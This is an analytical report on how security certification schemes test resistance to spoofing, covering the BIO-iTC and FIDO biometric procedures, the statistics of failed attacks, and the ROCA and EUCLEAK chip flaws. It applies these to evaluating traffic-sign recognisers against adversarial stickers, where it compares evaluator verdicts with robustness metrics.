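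The evaluator first chooses the species of fake to use. BIO-iTC publishes a "toolbox" for each type of sensor, with recipes, materials and a suggested attack rating for each fake. Its *Biometric PAD Toolbox Overview* (2022) allows evaluators to change a rating if they justify the change in their report.

The 2022 procedure then calls for the evaluator to make three fakes of each type for each of three test subjects. The evaluator must record how to reproduce each fake, and BIO-iTC recommends photographs or video of the important steps. The procedure also includes storage rules, because a glue fingerprint hardens and may work less well after a few weeks. The ETSI reports have no comparable protocol for stickers.

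The evaluator then presents each fake ten times. If there is at most one match, the product passes for that fake. If there are two, the evaluator tries ten more times. The product fails if there is a third match at any point.

Under this rule, if a fake has a 15% chance of working on each attempt, the product passes for that fake about 60% of the time. But the product has to pass for all nine fakes of the type, and if each works 15% of the time, it has only about a 1% chance of doing so. A good product can also fail by chance. If every fake works 5% of the time, well below the limit, the product still fails about a third of such tests.

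A product that passes goes on to penetration testing. The evaluator picks the most promising fakes, improves them using research papers and may try them any number of times within a week. The product fails if any fake reproducibly exceeds the permitted rate.

In this procedure, the attack rating determines which fakes count, and the error rate determines when a fake has succeeded. Suppose a face sensor claims PAD-L1. It fails if a video on a tablet, rated Basic, unlocks it on 25% of attempts. A silicone mask might work on 60% of attempts and still be only a residual vulnerability, because making one takes a stronger attacker. A sticker that works on only some approaches to a sign could be judged the same way.

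At PAD-L2 and PAD-L3, the module requires vulnerability analysis at AVA_VAN levels 2 and 3 but drops the design documents that evaluators normally receive at those levels. BIO-iTC expects attackers to have little or no knowledge of the system. A level 3 result for a fingerprint sensor therefore does not show whether the sensor would resist an attacker who has studied its network.

### How FIDO certification compares

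The FIDO Alliance runs its own certification outside the Common Criteria, using laboratories that it accredits. It sorts fakes into three levels based on the attack-potential factors. It leaves out knowledge of the product and access to it, since anyone can buy the device, and replaces them with how hard it is to obtain the victim's face or fingerprint.

| Level | Effort | Examples for face recognition |
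|---|---|---|
| A | A layman with standard equipment, up to a day | Printed photograph; video animated from one photograph with a cheap deepfake tool |
| B | A proficient person, up to a week | Paper mask; video of the victim |
| C | An expert with specialised or bespoke equipment, more than a week | Silicone mask; 3D-printed face |

Laboratories test six species from level A and eight from level B, and must tailor four of the eight to the product's technology. They do not test level C, so the certificate provides no evidence about how well the product resists silicone masks.

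For each species, the laboratory makes one fake for each of 15 people and tries each fake ten times, for a total of 210 fakes and 2,100 attempts across all species. At the two lower certification levels, the sensor may accept at most 15% of the attempts for each species, or 22 of 150. At the two higher levels, the limit is 7%, or 10 of 150. Products that check identities remotely must meet the 7% limit for each species and a 4% limit for all species together.

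The laboratory must also check that each fake is good enough, for example by using it on a similar system without attack detection. The same rule would be sensible for stickers, because if a sticker can't fool an undefended network, its failure against the product is very weak evidence that the product is robust.

The IAPAR limits are more lenient than they look because FIDO applies them to the measured rate, whereas it applies its FAR and FRR limits to the upper end of a confidence interval. A sensor that accepts 10 of 150 attacks meets the 7% limit, although its true rate could be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence. The FIDO Alliance argues that suppliers will aim well below the limit to avoid failing by chance.

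All ten acceptances could also come from the same fake. The product would still pass, even though one person in fifteen would have no protection against this species. BIO-iTC's 2022 rule is better on this point, because the product would fail after that fake's third match.

### What zero successes prove

Suppose a species has a true success rate of p. The chance that it never works in n independent attempts is

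(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test cannot exclude at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the "rule of three".

| Attempts without a success | Highest rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 10 (one fake) | 26% |
| 90 (one species under the 2022 BIO-iTC procedure) | 3.3% |
| 150 (one species under FIDO) | 2.0% |
| 2,100 (all 14 species under FIDO) | 0.14% |

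The FIDO Alliance uses 80% confidence for its FAR and FRR, which replaces the 3 with 1.61. For 150 attempts, this would reduce the figure from 2.0% to 1.1%, but only because the lower confidence level allows a greater risk of being wrong.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but ten attempts with the same gelatin finger are not independent. If a fake either always works or never does, the 150 attempts amount to only 15 observations, and the test can't rule out that 18% of such fakes work. The true upper limit lies between 2% and 18%, depending on how much the fakes vary in quality.

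The 0.14% figure applies to a mixture, in equal proportions, of the 14 species the laboratory tried. A fifteenth species could work every time and still be consistent with the results, because none of the 2,100 attempts used it.

Even if none of the 14 species works, up to 19% of all possible species might still work, and that figure assumes the 14 are a random sample. They aren't, because laboratories choose from known recipes, while an attacker looks for one that nobody has tested. Repeating attempts with the same fakes doesn't fix this.

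### New fakes and revised lists

Samsung's Galaxy S10 was the first phone whose fingerprint sensor received FIDO's biometric certification. In October 2019, users found that anyone's finger could unlock the phone through certain silicone screen protectors. Samsung explained that the sensor had mistaken a pattern in the silicone for the user's fingerprint, and released a software update.

The failure involved no copied finger, so a longer list of gelatin and glue recipes would probably not have revealed it. FIDO's current rules require laboratories to make sure that accessories the developer allows, such as a protective cover over a camera, don't interfere with recognition, but the rules don't cover accessories the developer never considered.

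Schemes revise their lists when new fakes appear. FIDO raised the number of level B species (types of fake) from six to eight in 2021 and added deepfake videos in August 2023. It has also tightened its limits on how often attacks may succeed. An early draft from 2018 would have let a product pass even if the most successful species worked on almost half of all attempts.

BIO-iTC updates each toolbox separately and has listed a fifth version for fingerprints, a fourth for faces, and a third each for eyes and veins. Evaluators normally use the version that is current when the evaluation starts, and the security target must name it. A buyer can therefore look up which fakes the laboratory had to try, and see that an older certificate doesn't cover newer recipes for making fakes.

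Version 2.1 of the module also has a new points table for rating attacks. The table is based on ISO proposals, and BIO-iTC will adopt ISO's final values if they differ (BIO-iTC's *Proposed Draft of the Biometric iTC PP-Module & Supporting Document v2.1 Overview*, 2026). StandICT.eu's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems Part 3* lists a replacement for ISO/IEC 19989-3 as under development.

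The lists deliberately omit injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a false image directly into the system. This resembles a digital attack on a sign recogniser. FIDO's presentation tests don't cover injection attacks, and its rules for remote identity checks only require the supplier to document its protections. A separate standard on detecting these attacks, ISO/IEC 25456, was at an early stage in March 2025 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *LS to CCUF March 2025*, 2025).

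Published lists also help suppliers prepare for the test. BIO-iTC's toolboxes are public, and FIDO laboratories must give the supplier their recipes well in advance. For this reason, Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend secret tests for vehicles. BIO-iTC's penetration test partly offsets the suppliers' advantage, because the evaluator can improve on the published recipes.

### From logins to road signs

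A scheme for traffic-sign recognisers could copy much of this procedure. A species would be a class of stickers designed and printed in the same way, and types of sign would replace test subjects. With 14 species, 15 types of sign and ten approaches for each combination, a laboratory would need 2,100 approaches. At two minutes per approach, that is 70 hours of driving, which seems feasible.

Defining a species would take more care than in biometrics. An attacker can compute a sticker for one network, so two stickers from the same printer may differ greatly in strength. Stickers computed with the product's own weights should be a separate species from stickers computed on a substitute network. The laboratory would need access to the weights to make the first kind, whereas BIO-iTC's module is written for attacks that use little or no such knowledge.

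The permitted error rates can't simply carry over to road-sign recognition, because a login can limit the number of attempts. FIDO allows at most five attempts for remote identity checks. If a fake works 7% of the time and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 30% chance of getting in before the system locks. A sticker on a road sign gets another attempt with every passing car. Even if it fails on all 150 test approaches, it might still work 2% of the time, and at that rate it has an 87% chance of fooling at least one of the next 100 cars.

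Rejecting a doubtful input is also safer at a login than in a car. A phone that rejects its owner can ask for a PIN, so a false rejection rate (FRR) of 5% is only a nuisance, but a car that ignores a suspicious speed limit sign needs another source for the limit, such as a map.

FIDO doesn't count it as an error if the sensor fails to respond to a fake, because the phone stays locked. But someone attacking stop-sign recognition wants the system not to respond. An evaluation scheme for road-sign recognition would therefore have to record missed signs as well as misread ones, with a separate limit for each.

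Preparing an attack is also easier against traffic-sign recognition. An attacker who wants to fool a face sensor needs a good picture of the victim, and the difficulty of getting one raises the attack's rating. Traffic signs are standardised and publicly visible, so an attacker can get the equivalent without difficulty.

Viewing conditions are probably the difference that adds the most testing time. A door camera stays in one place, and people stand at roughly the same distance from it each time. Cars approach a sign in different lanes, at different speeds, and in rain or low sun. Repeating the 2,100 approaches in four kinds of weather would take 280 hours, and each species would still get only ten approaches per type of sign in each kind of weather.

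## Whether evaluator findings or metrics are easier to verify

Biometric schemes use both an attack rating and an error rate. No such scheme exists yet for traffic-sign recognition, so a supplier might offer a carmaker only an evaluator's finding or only a robustness score. Outsiders can repeat a score more easily than they can check a finding, but the finding is usually more relevant to what could happen to the car.

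### Three claims about one recogniser

The following claims all concern version 4.2 of the same recogniser, and the figures are invented.

1. Verdict: a licensed laboratory has concluded that the camera, network and sign memory together resist attackers with up to Enhanced-Basic attack potential (AVA_VAN level 3).
2. Robust accuracy: the network names at least 600 of 1,000 published photographs correctly, whatever an attacker does to them, as long as no colour value changes by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.
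3. Combined claim: for each listed class of sticker, the complete recogniser misreads or misses the sign on at most 2% of approaches if the attack rates 0 to 9 points, and on at most 5% if it rates 10 to 13. The list, the ratings and the test protocol are public, and the claim lapses after two years or with the next software version.

| Test | Verdict | Robust accuracy | Combined claim |
|---|---|---|---|
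| Stated scope | Met: the product and its conditions of use | Met, but only for the network and these photographs | Met: the product, the signs and the driving conditions |
| Stated attacker | Met, as a number of points | Partly met: a limit on the picture, not a description of a person | Met: points and a class of sticker |
| Repeatability | Weak: depends on the second laboratory's skill and access | Good, if the network and photographs are available | Good for the error rates, weaker for the points |
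| Refuting observation | A working attack worth 13 points or fewer | Altered versions of 401 photographs that fool the network | An error rate clearly above the limit for a listed class |
| Period of validity | Up to five years under the EUCC | None stated | Two years, or until the next version |

An attack that takes little effort refutes the verdict, but the supplier can dispute the number of points it scores. If the supplier persuades the certification body that the attacker needed sensitive design documents, the score rises from 10 points to 17 and the verdict stands.

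The second claim avoids that argument because anyone who has the network can check a refutation, a set of 401 altered photographs, in minutes without judging anybody's expertise. Confirming the claim is much harder. Failed attacks give only an upper bound on robustness, so the supplier would need proofs for 600 photographs. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't cover other kinds of changes, such as adding a strip of white paper.

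A second laboratory could check the error rates in the combined claim by driving past the signs. At 95% confidence, it would need 149 approaches without an error to support the 2% limit for one class. The claim's weak point is its list of classes. If the claim covers only the listed classes, a new kind of sticker could fool every car without refuting it. If it covers every sticker rated at 13 points or fewer, the supplier is again promising that no successful attack exists within that rating, and only a search can support that. The combined claim therefore also needs a statement of how thoroughly someone searched for other classes.

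### The evaluator's case

A person can study a defence and design an attack to beat it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) did this with thirteen defences recently published at leading machine-learning conferences, and got past all of them. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that nobody can automate such attacks, because each needs careful tuning to the defence. AI agents now find weaknesses in conventional software on their own, so that conclusion may no longer hold. But a fixed suite of attacks still can't adapt to a defence that its programmers never saw.

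An evaluator can also put a sticker on a real sign and drive past it. This test matters because published scores poorly predicted results on commercial cars.

Finally, an attack rating describes a possible attacker, such as an expert with a month and only public information. The carmaker can therefore ask whether such a person would want to attack its cars, which it can't do with a limit of 8 on the change to each colour value.

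### The reply

Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws partly on experience as an evaluator in an accredited US laboratory. The Common Criteria methodology can prescribe functional tests step by step, but it can prescribe the search for vulnerabilities only as a process, because there are no instructions for finding an unknown flaw. The depth of the search therefore depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. The supplier also chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a commercial reason not to search too thoroughly.

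Patel's example is a certified PIN-entry terminal. Researchers defeated it by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line, which was cheaper than any attack the laboratory had thought of.

Outsiders can't easily judge how thorough an evaluator's search was, because the technical report goes to the certification body and stays confidential. The public gets the security target and a certification report. A critic who doubts the verdict on the recogniser may not be able to find out how many stickers the evaluator tried.

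A failed attack is hard to document, even in a full report. Patel describes a test in which a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection. The recording shows that the device closed the connection, but not why. Similarly, a video from the test car can show that the recogniser read the sign correctly, but not whether the sticker was an effective attack. The laboratory can demonstrate that it was by showing that the same sticker fools an undefended network.

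Patel's criticism has limits. It mainly concerns US evaluations, which assume an attacker with only Basic attack potential. Patel also describes vulnerability analysis as the area furthest from that hands-on experience. Finally, a certification body reviews the confidential report, so the laboratory isn't the only judge of its own work.

### Two flaws that evaluators missed

Certified chips from the German company Infineon provide the best-documented evidence of what laboratories can overlook.

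The ROCA flaw concerned RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key contains two secret prime numbers whose product is public, and working out the primes from that product should take far too long to be practical. Infineon's software used a shortcut to find primes quickly, which gave them a pattern that made the calculation feasible. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the computing time to break a key would cost $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2048-bit key and $40 to $80 for a 1024-bit key. The attacker needed only the public key, not the chip. About three weeks after the announcement, CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) mentioned more efficient attacks.

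The EUCLEAK flaw concerned ECDSA, another signature method. For each signature, the chip generates a secret one-time number and calculates its inverse. On Infineon's chips, the time this took depended on the secret number. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) opened a YubiKey, a small device for signing in to websites, and held a probe near the chip to record its electromagnetic emissions. A few minutes of recording and about a day of computing were enough to extract the key and clone the device for one account.

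| | ROCA | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|
| How long it went unnoticed | At least four years: in certified devices since 2012 or earlier, found in January 2017 | About 14 years |
| Evaluations passed | No published count seems to exist | About 80 at AVA_VAN level 4 or 5, from 2010 to 2024 |
| What the attacker needs | The public key and computing time | The opened device and about €10,000 of equipment |

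The certifiers' public answers dealt mainly with repairs. For ROCA, most of what is public comes from the manufacturer, Infineon. According to its *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the BSI had certified the software, and nobody discovered a mathematical weakness during certification. Infineon developed a corrected version with the researchers, its customers and the German certification body, and put it through certification again. The BSI doesn't seem to have published its own account of why the evaluations missed the flaw.

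Roche informed Infineon, the BSI and the French agency ANSSI about EUCLEAK in April 2024 and published the attack in September. According to the BSI's answers in heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the agency had issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with updated software and was still analysing other products. It had also established that the German identity card was not vulnerable. The answers do not explain how the flaw went undetected in so many evaluations.

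### What the two flaws say about the verdicts

Whether EUCLEAK refutes the certificates depends on its rating. The rough estimates below use ENISA's current points for smartcards. The omitted factors, such as knowledge of the product, score 0 because Roche used public information and a card anyone could buy.

| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the attack | Over four months (6), expert (5), standard equipment (1) | Over four months (6), expert (5), specialised equipment (3) |
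| Repeating it | Under a day (3), proficient (2), standard equipment (2) | Under a week (4), expert (4), specialised equipment (4) |
| Total | 19 | 26 |

Level 5 requires at least 31 points, so a chip with this flaw fails under either estimate. At level 4, which requires 25, it fails under the lower estimate and passes under the higher one. Part of the difference between the estimates comes from an oscilloscope costing about €30,000, which Roche used but considers unnecessary. Even when an attack is public and described in detail, the verdict can depend on which evaluator scores it.

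The 80 evaluations were hardly independent. If they had been, and each had just a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been 0.95^80, or less than 2%. They more likely missed it for shared reasons. The chips used related software, and evaluators reuse earlier results when a product changes only slightly. Roche also knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the algorithm, so evaluators working from known attacks had little reason to try it. Certificates for recognisers that contain the same network are not independent either, so ten of them should count as little more than one.

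The two discoveries support different sides of the argument. Nemec and colleagues noticed the ROCA pattern through statistics on a large number of keys, without taking a chip apart. Anyone can now test a key with their free software, which is the kind of check that supporters of metrics want. Roche found EUCLEAK by investigating a calculation whose running time varied surprisingly. The project lasted two years, with long pauses, and Roche gave up on it once. No standard test suite would have done this work, but a laboratory with only a few weeks to spare would not have done it either.

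Two famous failures are not enough to estimate a failure rate. *sec-certs* (2023) describes an automated analysis of tens of thousands of certification documents, which links certified products to a public database of vulnerabilities. The analysis can show which certified products have known flaws, but not how many flaws laboratories found and suppliers corrected before certification. Evaluators would want to cite the number of corrected flaws to defend their work.

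### Would a second evaluator agree?

No published study seems to have asked several laboratories to rate the same attack independently. There is only indirect evidence.

Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019), in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, interviewed 18 experts on two standards, the Common Criteria and DO-178C, which covers aircraft software. The Common Criteria experts reported differences between US and European practice and had particular trouble reaching consistent judgements on complex systems. One policymaker rejected source code reviews partly because they gave "no sense of consistency". The US scheme responded by prescribing exact tests for each type of product. The aviation experts were much happier with their evaluators' consistency, and mentioned yearly meetings, continuous training and agreed positions on particular technologies. These findings are the opinions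 of people who had worked with the standards, not measurements.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026), by staff of Italy's cybersecurity agency, tries to predict attack potential from a vulnerability's CVSS score. It uses 20 vulnerabilities that a single evaluator had found, because different evaluators might interpret the factors differently. The best formula matched the evaluator's level for 12 of the 20, but was too low for four and too high for four, so it can't yet replace the evaluator. The study doesn't show whether a second evaluator would have agreed with the first on more than 12.

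Two studies of AI security measured agreement, though on different tasks. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. Most disagreements arose where a document described a control but nothing showed that the system enforced it.

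Agreement was higher in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which concerns a payment protocol for AI agents. Eight raters sorted threats into severity bands after practising on two examples. Pairs of raters chose the same band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of 120 ratings matched the original rater's.

Clear instructions and practice examples may therefore help, but both studies gave the raters something definite to score, whereas an evaluator first has to find the attack. Evaluators who agree to within one level can also still reach different verdicts, because one level of attack potential can separate a pass from a fail.

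### Experts against automated attacks

There also seems to be no published trial that compares experts with automated attacks on a vision system under equal conditions. The work by Tramèr and colleagues comes closest, and its results support both sides. Experts broke all thirteen defences, but the defences' own developers had already tried adaptive attacks and failed to break them. An attack designed by a person is therefore not always a strong test, because the result depends on who designs it.

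*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, explains why it is difficult to compare human and automated attackers fairly. Open competitions attract both highly skilled attackers and beginners, so the average human result understates what the best people can do. Programs make many more attempts than people, often by orders of magnitude, so counting attempts before the first success makes programs look worse, even if they finish sooner.

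A fair trial on the recogniser would give both sides the same network, hours and budget. Each would then submit its best sticker for tests on a real sign. The road tests would reduce the program's speed advantage, because driving past a sign takes two minutes whichever side designed the sticker.

### Fixing the effort in advance

Even if nobody can guarantee that two evaluators are equally skilled, a scheme can give them the same amount of time, as in CEN's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (EN 17640, 2022). The organisation running a certification scheme first assesses the risks in its field and assigns an attack potential to each assurance level. It then selects the evaluation tasks, which must include penetration testing at the "high" assurance level, and sets parameters such as the number of working days. The standard also describes what evaluators need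 to know for each task. It can't be used alone, so someone would still have to write the requirements for traffic-sign recognition.

This lets a buyer compare results. If two recognisers have each withstood 15 days of attacks by evaluators with similar training and access, the buyer knows that neither supplier got an easier test by paying for less time.

A pass under the Common Criteria is a verdict that the product resists a certain attacker, whereas a pass under a fixed budget shows only that evaluators found no successful attack in the time available. A product can therefore pass a fixed-budget evaluation and still be vulnerable to that attacker.

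Suppose a sticker that fools the recogniser takes an expert 20 working days to find on average, and that each day offers the same chance of success. The attack scores 4 points for a month's work, 6 for expertise and 1 for easy access, or 11 in total, so the recogniser should fail at level 3. An evaluator with 15 days has a 1 − e^(−15/20), or 53%, chance of finding it. The recogniser would pass almost half of such evaluations. Doubling the time would raise the chance of finding the sticker to 78%.

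CEN warns in a note to the standard that fixed-time schemes are unlikely to cover Moderate or High attack potential, because evaluators would probably need detailed documentation to match attackers at those levels. That leaves Basic and Enhanced-Basic, and a sign recogniser cannot practically go beyond Enhanced-Basic under the EUCC currently.

A fixed budget can also benefit suppliers whose products are awkward to test. Patel found that evaluators cover less where testing is hardest, and that they sometimes had to copy their own tools onto a device before testing it. If a recogniser takes three days to connect to the test equipment, the evaluator has three fewer days to test it with stickers. A scheme could prevent this by counting the evaluator's time only once the equipment works.

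The most useful report would describe the evaluators' effort: "Two evaluators with access to the network's weights spent 15 days designing stickers, and none worked on more than 5% of approaches." The combined claim lacks this information. With it, another laboratory could spend the same time with the same access and see whether it did better.

### Is a failed attack evidence of resistance?

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the attacker would probably have succeeded against a weak product. Supporters of metrics and of evaluators both have to address this, because a robustness score also counts the images on which an attack failed.

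Suppose the carmaker thinks there is a 50% chance that a cheap sticker attack exists. If a laboratory that detects such attacks 80% of the time finds none, that chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the laboratory detects 20% of them, the chance falls only to about 44%, so the certificate provides very little assurance.

Certification bodies don't publish this detection rate, but they could measure it. They could give several laboratories a recogniser for which they already have a working sticker, and count how many laboratories find an attack at least as easy to carry out. The same trial would show how closely the laboratories' ratings agree. Metrics are easier to check this way, because anyone can already run an automated attack on networks with known weaknesses and count how many of those weaknesses it finds.

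### Do the limits describe real attackers?

Limits on colour values don't constrain an attacker who puts white tape on a road sign. But the points for expertise and time are estimates too. Nobody can check whether a real attacker would steal the sign instead, or would spend a day or three months on a sticker, without a confirmed attack on a car in ordinary traffic.

The evaluator still has the better argument. During the test, an expert can notice and report that a cheap object outside the chosen limit works as an attack, while a program restricted to that limit will never try it. More realistic limits would narrow the gap, but someone has to think of them first.

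### Who can check the result?

As long as carmakers keep their networks secret, the only outsider able to recompute a score may be a second laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. In that case, scores have a smaller advantage in verifiability over evaluators' verdicts than they appear to, although the second laboratory can still repeat a calculation more reliably than a search for weaknesses.

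Outsiders can demonstrate a failure much more easily than they can confirm a success. Roche published a detailed account of EUCLEAK, which exposed a flaw that 80 evaluations had missed, and *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group set out to reproduce the attack. But Roche declined Infineon's offer of a chip with the corrected software, because the correction would have been hard to check without the source code. Roche left that check to the evaluation laboratories, which can see the code.

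For the recogniser, the laboratory could publish the print files of its failed stickers along with the error rates, so that another laboratory could check the results by printing the stickers and repeating the drives. Publishing a successful sticker is riskier, because a layman could then use it against any car that hasn't received the update. The laboratory could give those files to the certification body and the carmaker immediately, and publish them once the vulnerable version is no longer on the road.
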